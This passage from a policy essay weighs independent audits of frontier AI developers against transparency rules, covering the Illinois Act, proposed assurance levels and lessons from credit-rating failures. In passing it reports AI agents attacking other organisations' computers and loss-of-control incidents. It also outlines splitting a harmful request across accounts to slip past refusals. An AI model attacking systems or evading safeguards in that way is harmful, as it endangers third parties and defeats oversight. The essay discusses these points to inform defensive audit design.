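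A ban on lying works less well against mistakes than against deliberate deception. Anthropic wanted enforcement to concentrate on "purposeful misconduct", but a company can publish a false account of its safeguards because nobody there has noticed a fault in them. Employees can't report a failure they don't know about. An auditor might also miss it, but would be responsible for looking for it.

A law that relies on punishing lies needs specific commitments just as much as an audit law does. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", and points out that nobody can meaningfully audit it. Proving it false in court would be just as hard.

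Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to require independent audits and binding standards, citing the summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A defender of transparency could answer that the whistleblower accounts show employees speaking up. Settling this would require knowing how often employees stay silent, and whether those who speak up do so before or after the harm.

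### Standards that nobody has written

The trade groups' main objection was that the Illinois Act tells auditors to follow accepted standards that don't exist for frontier AI safety. Bos argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" to apply "non-existent standards" or risk penalties. She also complained that the bill forbade "unreasonable" catastrophic risk without specifying whether a 0.1 per cent chance was reasonable, or 0.01 per cent. She said an auditor who certified compliance with such a rule would be engaged in "theater". CCIA predicted "process for process's sake".

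In 2025, Anthropic worried that rigid government standards would do harm because evaluation methods go out of date within months. If a law names a test, companies will have to keep passing it, and auditors will keep confirming that they passed, even after the test has stopped measuring anything useful.

The more precisely a law describes the audit, the sooner the description may become obsolete, while a looser law leaves companies unsure what they must do, so a single clause is unlikely to have both problems. Illinois chose the looser option. The NYU Stern centre defends this choice by noting that a compliance audit doesn't require agreement on how to measure safety. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the test it promised even if experts disagree about the test's value. I think this refutes the claim that auditing is impossible, though it doesn't make the audit very informative.

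The centre also argues that the 2028 start leaves time to develop methods, and that the law will create demand for people who can use them. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, thought many of those people already existed, citing small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. These replies depend on evidence about current audit methods and the number of competent auditors.

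Some supporters of the bill also worry about early standards. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, whom Schweikert quotes, called the bill a positive development but feared that its modest requirements could get "locked in as the long-term norm".

### Cost and the large incumbents

Bos argues that spending on compliance leaves developers less money for capabilities and safety research. She expects small companies to suffer most. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers.

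This is a weak description of SB 315, because a company above the Act's $500 million revenue threshold can afford a lawyer. Kudon's point is stronger for the future, when rapid growth in AI may bring many more companies above the threshold. A fixed cost would then be a greater burden on the newer ones. If an audit cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 1 per cent of it on the audit, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent.

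This could give the largest developers a reason to welcome audits. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned about "regulatory moats" in a September paper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic's support for SB 315 fits that suspicion, but also the simpler explanation that they think audits are useful. Large companies also weren't all on the same side. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the bill.

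The available estimates don't measure the cost of auditing one frontier developer. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, expects compliance with AI rules in general to cost billions of dollars across the economy. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. Supporters who say audits are affordable need actual prices, and critics who fear that audits will protect incumbents need evidence about companies near the threshold.

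### More people with the secrets

Auditors need access to confidential information, and some outside assessors work with models whose safeguards developers have weakened or removed. Anyone who stole that access could make dangerous requests without the usual filters. An auditor with several developers as clients would also hold the secrets of competing companies, probably with a smaller security team than any of them. A developer that publishes a transparency report instead can leave out the sensitive parts, so no more people are able to leak them.

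Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, which acknowledges this risk, evaluators would need security in proportion to their access and could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information. Such rules, like the Illinois limits on copying and note-taking, make a leak less likely but the auditor's work somewhat harder. The six METR researchers at Anthropic presumably add little to the risk from employees who already have similar access, whereas a new firm that stored copies on its own computers would add more. The size of the risk depends on auditors' security records and on what they take away with them.

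### Doing the minimum

The last objection is that an organisation assessed only because the law requires it is more likely to do the minimum, as Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology explains in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Its staff may then give the assessor less of the support needed for deeper changes. A company that invites an assessor in may want to know what the assessor finds.

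O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues offer this as advice to people designing evaluations, so they should not be counted as opponents of auditing. The same incentive affects compulsory transparency, because a company that must publish a framework can publish the vaguest one the law allows. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind California's two auditor laws, points out in the same report that voluntary assessments can also be for show. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. O'Shaughnessy and Bauer-Kahan make opposite predictions about how companies respond to compulsion, and the experience of other industries with compulsory inspection is the best available test of them.

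## The case for recurring independent audits

Readers of a transparency report can't tell what the developer has left out, and supporters of audits start from that problem. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is the fullest statement of their case. It proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information repeatedly examine the companies building the most capable models. Miles Brundage, its first author, worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser. After leaving in October 2024, he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

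### Secrets, expertise and self-interest

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have good reasons to keep some safety information secret, that most outsiders couldn't interpret it anyway, and that developers have a stake in what the information shows.

The secrecy is often legitimate, because details of a weapons test or a filter could help attackers. A law requiring more publication can't close this part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues also expect public information to become less useful over time, because as products combine several interacting models, their answers will reveal less about how they work.

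A hospital or bank that wants to use a model lacks the expertise to judge a test of the model's hacking ability. Without a shared assessment, every large customer has to investigate for itself, and small customers have to guess. Brundage gave Kahn the example of someone buying a vacuum cleaner, who relies on an independent laboratory to have checked that the battery won't catch fire.

The company that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release also loses money if it delays the release, so managers may press safety staff to test less or to approve a model early. Self-interest can cause harm even when nobody lies, because colleagues who have worked closely together on a safeguard may stop looking for ways it could fail.

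The case for an auditor is strongest when the evidence is secret, hard to read and held by an interested party all at once, as it often is in frontier AI. Each of these problems would have a simpler remedy if it occurred alone. A developer could file its secrets with a regulator, academics could explain a technical report, and courts could punish lies.

Audits could also give careful companies a commercial return on their safety spending, provided that less careful companies can't pass and customers care about the result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some frontier developers sell little or nothing to outside customers, so they doubt that the market alone will get every developer audited.

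Government inspectors could do the same work, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. Most governments struggle to hire and keep the experts needed, and a government that both regulated and audited AI companies would hold a lot of power over them. Their own figures complicate the hiring argument, since the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, has at most about 50 employees.

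In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that people can accept the case for audits without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. If AI resembles electricity or the internet, it should get the kind of outside testing that grew up around those technologies, and if it is more dangerous, the need is greater. The argument is plausible even without the chart he uses to illustrate it, which compares how much scrutiny different technologies receive. He made the chart by asking AI systems to score the technologies, and he warns readers not to take its details too seriously.

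The idea has wide support. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators. It also reports that nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement supporting independent evaluation. Some supporters would gain from an audit requirement. Evaluators would get more work, and AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes AI standards and wants someone to check compliance with them. Brundage says that no donor provides most of AVERI's funding.

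### What an auditor does at the company

Suppose a developer reports that it tested a new model's hacking ability, that the results fell below its danger threshold, and that a safety committee then approved the release. An auditor would have to establish whether each of these claims is true.

The auditor should select records at random, because a company that picks them can leave out the bad ones. Suppose staff removed unwelcome results from 5 per cent of a large set of test records. An auditor who reads 20 records at random has a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one altered record, and one who reads 60 has a 95 per cent chance. The auditor must still recognise the alteration, but an audit that lasts months can support a firmer conclusion than one that lasts two weeks because the auditor has time to read more records.

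The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests with the same questions and settings to see whether the scores match. New tests that the company hasn't seen can show whether the model does well only on familiar questions. The auditor can also compare statistical patterns in answers from the tested model and the one customers use, to confirm that they are the same model.

Records and interviews show how the company made its decision. The committee's approval may be dated before the final test results. The person who wrote the release policy may describe it differently from the engineer who has to follow it under a deadline. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff in several departments, because a written procedure doesn't show what people do when following it is inconvenient.

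Auditors must also be free to follow unexpected leads. If an engineer mentions an internal version of the model with fewer restrictions, an auditor whose contract covers only the public product may have to ignore it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to widen the inquiry as they go. They also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors can.

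During an audit, the developer wants to keep its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, secret. The auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that the developer can't train the next model on them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested one solution on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The parties first approved the code that would run inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. The weights and AVERI's questions then entered the enclave in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run.

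The Google test was an advance because earlier trials of this kind had used small models that weren't in commercial use. But it covered only harmful requests to a single model, and an auditor can't learn from a sealed computer whether managers ignored a warning.

An auditor who correctly repeats a poor test will get the same poor result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much outside the test settings. This seriously limits what auditors can conclude about a model's future behaviour, but it doesn't stop them from checking whether the company ran its tests.

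### How a true finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about one model and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating one part of the company as if it represented the whole.

One cause is configuration drift. An AI product's behaviour depends on its filters, standing instructions and tools as well as its model. An auditor might examine a product in March and correctly report that it blocks dangerous requests. In April the developer might retrain the filter to reject fewer harmless questions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or let the model browse the web. The March finding would then no longer describe the product, even though the model is the same.

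An auditor may also examine the wrong system. A developer has many models at any time, including research versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The best-known model is probably the best protected, so a good result for it may be weak evidence about the others. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms raise a similar problem.

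Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack but answer a series of innocent-looking questions that together amount to a plan. Someone can spread those questions over several accounts so no single conversation looks suspicious. If the company tests the model's refusals and its account monitoring separately, both may pass without anyone testing for this attack. Conversely, strong controls outside the model can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

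A developer may secure its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had tested.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, a shift that Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Besides models and their safeguards, auditors would examine how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware. Hardware use matters because training a large model takes many chips for a long time. If the company's records don't account for all its computing time, it may have a model the auditor doesn't know about.

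A wider audit is also less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds many more sources of variation to the results. Auditors can give a fairly exact answer about one model or a rougher answer about the company, which is what the public wants to know about. It is probably best to do both and state which conclusions apply to the model and which to the company.

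The proposal covers more kinds of harm than most competing proposals, including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and harms to users such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Broadband Breakfast reports that a paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticises industry proposals for concentrating on catastrophic risk, which may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Brundage and colleagues' list partly answers this criticism, although it leaves out slower social changes such as the loss of human skills.

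### Why auditors have to come back

Companies and their products change too quickly for one audit to stay accurate for long. Dean Ball, who advises AVERI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that developers used to release new models every six to nine months and now release them every three to four. He thinks AI systems that help with AI research could shorten this to one or two months. An auditor who examines the newest model once a year would miss two or three releases at the present pace, and perhaps as many as eleven at the faster one.

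Some of what auditors check changes faster than the rest, so Brundage and colleagues propose three schedules. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as who has the authority to stop a release, once or twice a year. A large training run, a new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review. Software would continuously monitor filters and model behaviour and alert the auditor to changes. A yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require from 2028, suits the slow-moving matters far better than the other two tasks.

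Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire. A certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Auditors will never finish if every small update counts, but if very few do, certificates will remain valid after the facts behind them have changed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold.

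Someone can accept that outsiders lack good evidence without supporting compulsory audits or safety standards. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes the present system as "faith in the frontier labs", but he opposes imposing safety standards on frontier models for now because he doubts that policymakers could design them well.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Someone who hears that a company "passed an audit" can't tell whether the auditor spent two weeks there or two years. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to fix this by stating how much confidence the auditor's work can support. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The table gives the proposal's details and its January 2026 estimates of readiness.

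| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests; brief attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards or documents | Hidden systems; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
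| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety documents; decision records | Repeating company tests; matching the tested model to the released one; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of results; broken procedures in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
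| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internal workings; training data; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as managers make them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Uncertain; possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access to the organisation, its hardware and tamper-evident logs | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; physical tests of chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain; possibly late 2027, with investment |

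The two lower levels differ more than their names suggest, because only an AAL-2 auditor checks what the company did. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit in some other fields, but they include it because it provides better evidence than self-assessment.

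They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At both levels the auditor assumes that the company isn't practising sophisticated deception, so these audits mainly guard against mistakes, carelessness and selective reporting. Investigating a suspected secret project would need AAL-3, and two rival governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty would need AAL-4.

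Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the Illinois threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue. These estimates come from people who favour audits, but the AAL-2 figure would have to be far too low for the audit to be a heavy burden on a company that size.

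The readiness estimates deserve more doubt. Elsewhere in the proposal, Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least "very difficult" at the time of writing and AAL-4 as "infeasible", so the 2027 dates are closer to targets than forecasts. Even AAL-2 depends on agreed methods. AEF-1 is the first standard from a forum of AI evaluators that includes AVERI. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for frontier audits.

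Progress has been uneven since then. METR's near-employee access at Anthropic resembles an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues suggest as a low-technology route to continuous monitoring. This access goes beyond AAL-1 but falls short of the full access that AAL-3 requires, because it excludes details of the model architecture. The secure-enclave test with Google is a step towards the technology for the higher levels, but it was much narrower than a company audit.

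### What a clean report is worth

A clean report should make readers less worried, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the company has a serious deficiency. Let *m* be the chance that a deficient company still gets a clean report, and *c* the chance that a sound company gets one. After a clean report, the chance of a deficiency is:

(*p* × *m*) ÷ (*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

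The following numbers are all invented. Suppose that *p* is 30 per cent and *c* is 95 per cent, so that auditors wrongly criticise one sound company in 20. A weak auditor gives clean reports to 80 per cent of deficient companies:

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 26.5%

The reader has learned very little, because a clean report from this auditor is almost as likely for a bad company as for a good one. A careful auditor misses only 30 per cent of deficiencies:

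(0.30 × 0.30) ÷ (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.09 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 11.9%

Now suppose that the same careful auditor finds 70 per cent of deficiencies, but someone suppresses half of those findings before publication. The other half, 35 per cent, reach the public, so 65 per cent of deficient companies appear clean:

(0.30 × 0.65) ÷ (0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.195 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 22.7%

Suppression removes about three-fifths of the benefit of the careful audit, even though the auditor is just as skilled. Readers who don't know about the suppression will believe the chance is 11.9 per cent, about half the true figure. The value of a clean report therefore depends on both whether auditors find problems and whether they are free to report them.

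An unfavourable report can be more informative than a clean one. Of 1,000 companies, the careful auditor would, with no reports suppressed, criticise 210 of the 300 deficient ones and 35 of the 700 sound ones. A company that receives an unfavourable report therefore has an 86 per cent chance of being deficient, up from 30 per cent. The report informs outsiders but doesn't make the company fix anything. Bogen, quoted in Broadband Breakfast, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

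The calculation also shows why audits should recur. Suppose that after the careful auditor's clean report, a company with no serious deficiency has a 2 per cent chance each month of developing one, and nobody finds or fixes any. The chance of a deficiency then rises from 11.9 per cent to 22 per cent after six months and 31 per cent after a year, which is slightly higher than before the audit. A new audit would lower it again, though by less if the auditor keeps overlooking the same things.

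## The case that company-hired auditors give false assurance

Some critics of private auditing want AI companies to face more oversight than they do now. They agree that outsiders can't rely on a developer's own account, but they expect a developer that can pick its own auditor to pick a lenient one. The public would then trust a company that nobody had checked properly.

### A market in regulators

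*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the fullest version of the system these critics attack. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They think that officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies have this knowledge but aren't accountable to voters for deciding how much risk or discrimination is acceptable.

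Hadfield and Clark would therefore have government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to devise ways of achieving them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one, and could switch. For biological weapons, a government expert group would license firms that try to break models' safeguards. A firm would have to convince the group that its methods justify "high confidence" that a model won't help attackers produce biological toxins.

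Licensing is supposed to stop private regulators from winning customers by being lenient. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, because they would all have to achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep their licences. The government would test their work and could suspend or revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark also expect regulators to expose rivals that cheat.

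Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, promotes a similar system of independent verification organisations and backed California's SB 813. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* after AI agents attacked other organisations' computers in July 2026. They pointed out that the public knew about the failures only because the companies had disclosed them. They think a legal requirement would turn verification into a profession and give insurers a trusted basis for judging catastrophic risk.

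Fathom has described verification as voluntary for developers, who would get a trusted signal and more legal certainty in return. But Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that catastrophic risks are too serious to leave participation optional. It also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones. Even so, Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers use competing verifiers, and the critics object to that competition.

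### Why a verifier might go easy

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at RAND, argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that licensed verifiers would do the minimum. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and every verifier would certify the same government standard, so verifiers would compete on speed and price. One that ran extra tests would charge more and might delay a profitable release.

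If a lenient verifier lets a dangerous model through, the penalty may be small and come years later. Scholl's example is the $745,000 fine for the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Much of the harm would also fall on people who had no say in choosing the verifier. A business buying an AI model may welcome light checks if other people would suffer most from a disaster, whereas someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because it might burn down.

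Losing a licence is a much heavier penalty than a fine, but it deters less when a verifier has few clients. Suppose a verifier has five clients of equal size, and one will leave if the verifier is strict. Being strict costs it a fifth of its income, while being lenient costs it all of its income if the government finds out and revokes its licence. A verifier that cares only about income will be strict only if it thinks leniency carries more than a one-in-five chance of losing its licence. With 50 clients, the threshold would be one in 50. Frontier AI has few developers, and Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three companies couldn't sustain a competitive market of regulators.

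The client's threat works only if a more lenient verifier exists. A government could remove the threat by holding every verifier to a demanding standard, so Scholl is wrong to treat leniency as inevitable. But the government would have to recognise poor verification before a disaster, and catastrophes, unlike car crashes, are too rare for it to do this by counting them. If lenient verification raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of ten years without one. Officials would have to retest models themselves or find some other way to judge the verifiers' work.

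*Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory study of regulatory markets, warns governments against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would adapt to how hard regulators were looking, which would discourage regulators from developing better methods. The study recommends rewarding regulators by default, except when the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. This again depends on the government discovering the miss.

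Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a verifier. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. But it seems competition could survive, because the government could give more assignments to verifiers whose findings held up when someone repeated their tests. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate. Experiments in other industries have changed how auditors are paid and assigned.

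### Credit ratings before 2008

Scholl's main precedent is the credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the organisations that issue the debt. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and divided each bundle into slices. Investors in the top slice were paid first, and those in the bottom slice took the first losses. So a bank could get a triple-A rating, the safest grade, for a slice of a bundle of risky loans if an agency agreed that few enough borrowers would default at once.

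A bank that disliked one rating agency's view could hire another. Gary Witt, a former manager at Moody's, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that bankers threatened to do so "all of the time". In its 2011 report, the commission found that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year.

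Regulation gave investors a reason to want high credit ratings even if they doubted them. From 2001, an American bank had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 against $100 of triple-A securities made from such mortgages.

Scholl says the government had certified the credit rating agencies, just as it would license AI verifiers. Hadfield and Clark reply that the agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. Both descriptions are largely right. The Securities and Exchange Commission began recognising certain agencies in 1975 so that its rules could rely on their ratings, but Congress gave it formal power to oversee them only in 2006. The government had endorsed the agencies without checking whether their ratings were accurate. This is strong evidence against licensing without supervision, but weaker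 evidence against a licence that depends on tested results.

Payment by issuers explains only part of the rating agencies' failure on mortgage securities. The agencies had charged issuers for three decades, yet their ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better. The economist Lawrence White suggested in *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) that the difference lay partly in the issuers' power. Thousands of companies and governments issued ordinary bonds, so no single one had much power over an agency, whereas a handful of banks brought in most of the mortgage business. Mortgage securities were also newer and more complicated, and the agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country, a mistake that honest analysts could also have made. Auditing frontier AI resembles rating mortgage securities more than rating bonds, because it involves few customers,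 complex products and unproven methods of measuring risk.

The penalties came as slowly as Scholl says. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, and both companies survived.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid debts and losses before it collapsed in December 2001. Enron had paid the firm $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. After the scandal, clients left Andersen, and it stopped auditing public companies in 2002. A ruined reputation can therefore destroy an auditor quickly, but Scholl notes that governments have since deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, for fear of leaving too few. Governments could protect AI verifiers for the same reason if only a few are competent.

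### When a false certificate is worse than none

Researchers use the term "audit-washing" for audits that protect a company's reputation more than the public. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), compare it to "greenwashing" and warn that inadequate audits can give false assurance that a company follows laws and norms. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power described how auditors often check whether an organisation has a system of controls, which can reassure people without showing whether the organisation does good work.

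An audit can give false assurance even if the auditor is honest. In 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, said an outside audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. The auditor had examined only one use of the software, ready-made tests for people early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution criticised the company for presenting a narrow audit as broader reassurance.

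Even a careless auditor may find something, but a weak audit does harm when people take more risks because of it. In the earlier example, a weak auditor's clean report lowered the chance of a serious deficiency from 30 to 26.5 per cent. If harm rises in proportion to use, and the audit fixes nothing, expected harm from the certified company will exceed its original level once customers use its product about 13 per cent more (30 ÷ 26.5 ≈ 1.13). Customers who mistake the weak auditor for a careful one might increase their use by much more.

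A law can make a false certificate more dangerous by attaching benefits to it, as bank regulators did with credit ratings. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that certificates under Connecticut's new pilot scheme would help companies in court but not fully shield them from liability. Someone harmed by a wrongly certified product might have a weaker case than if nobody had certified it. The essay recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money.

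Once a private verifier has approved a model, governments may also put off their own inspections, and the developer's safety staff may find it harder to argue for delaying its release. The critics' case is therefore strongest against a simple pass that brings legal benefits, and much weaker against a report that states what the auditor couldn't check and gives the company no legal protection.

### Public inspectors

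The obvious alternative is for the government to examine the models, because a public inspector doesn't depend on developers for business and they can't threaten to go elsewhere. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says third-party audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentary newsletter Amuse on X. Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, argues that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release.

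In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield asks why Congress shouldn't simply fund tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. She answers that the necessary tests don't exist yet, and that a private market would attract the money and talent to invent them. Hadfield and Clark add that governments struggle to recruit top engineers and don't reward them for taking the risks that innovation requires. More money might help. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the June draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire top engineers.

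The shortage of public experts is also a problem for private verification. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will need more technical staff to oversee private regulators, because officials who can't test a model will struggle to tell whether a verifier has tested it well. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning, since American aviation regulators had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work and lacked the money to supervise it properly.

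A more serious objection to public inspectors is that they may come under political pressure. In June 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after release, citing national security. Anthropic said rival models could do the same things and, according to Hadfield, complained that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Officials later let about 100 named companies and agencies use Anthropic's latest models. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, described this as banning and unbanning products "with no process or transparency".

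The White House also planned a voluntary scheme under which developers could submit models up to 30 days before release. Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that officials would test the models' hacking abilities against classified benchmarks and didn't intend to publish the framework. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the officials had been lenient to a favoured company or harsh to a critic of the government.

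Freedman hopes that independent verifiers would "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl replies that the fact that vaccines are safe hasn't protected them from politics. A verifier whose licence depends on the Commerce Department might face the same pressure as a civil servant, though a developer could look for a second opinion. Concentrated power is also a worry, because an agency that both tests models and decides on their release could block a company for years. Private verifiers could cause similar delays if only a few had licences. Amuse on X reports that the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, examine the market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence.

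Public inspectors could also check the private verifiers instead of replacing them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the example of the verifier with five clients, such a body could make leniency unprofitable by retesting a random quarter of certified models, provided it recognised poor work and always withdrew the licence.

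## Whether publication makes companies truthful and careful

People who favour transparency without compulsory audits expect publication to make developers report more honestly and handle their models more carefully if outsiders can compare claims, expose mistakes and punish lies. AI developers have published safety information for several years. Economists have also measured what happened when governments made information public about restaurants, workplaces, mines and surgeons.

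### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, is the most systematic measure of AI companies' openness. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, such as their sources of training data, the risks they tested for before release and how they report misuse. Seven companies wrote reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with help from AI agents, whose results they checked by hand.

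The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reason to aim for a high one.

The fall in scores since 2024 is less dramatic than it looks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed the original criteria for the first time in 2025. They also scored some companies for the first time. Six companies lost an average of 15.5 points between the two editions, but Meta and Mistral account for 71 per cent of the total loss. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, which the new criteria alone might explain, and OpenAI lost 14. It is safer to conclude that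 openness is low and has not steadily improved than that it has collapsed.

Business customers may lead AI companies to disclose more. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Unlike members of the public, companies that buy AI for their own products can demand answers before they sign a contract.

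The index measures how much a company discloses, so a false statement could score as well as a true one. It came out in December 2025, the month before California's SB 53 took effect, so it mostly describes what companies disclosed voluntarily.

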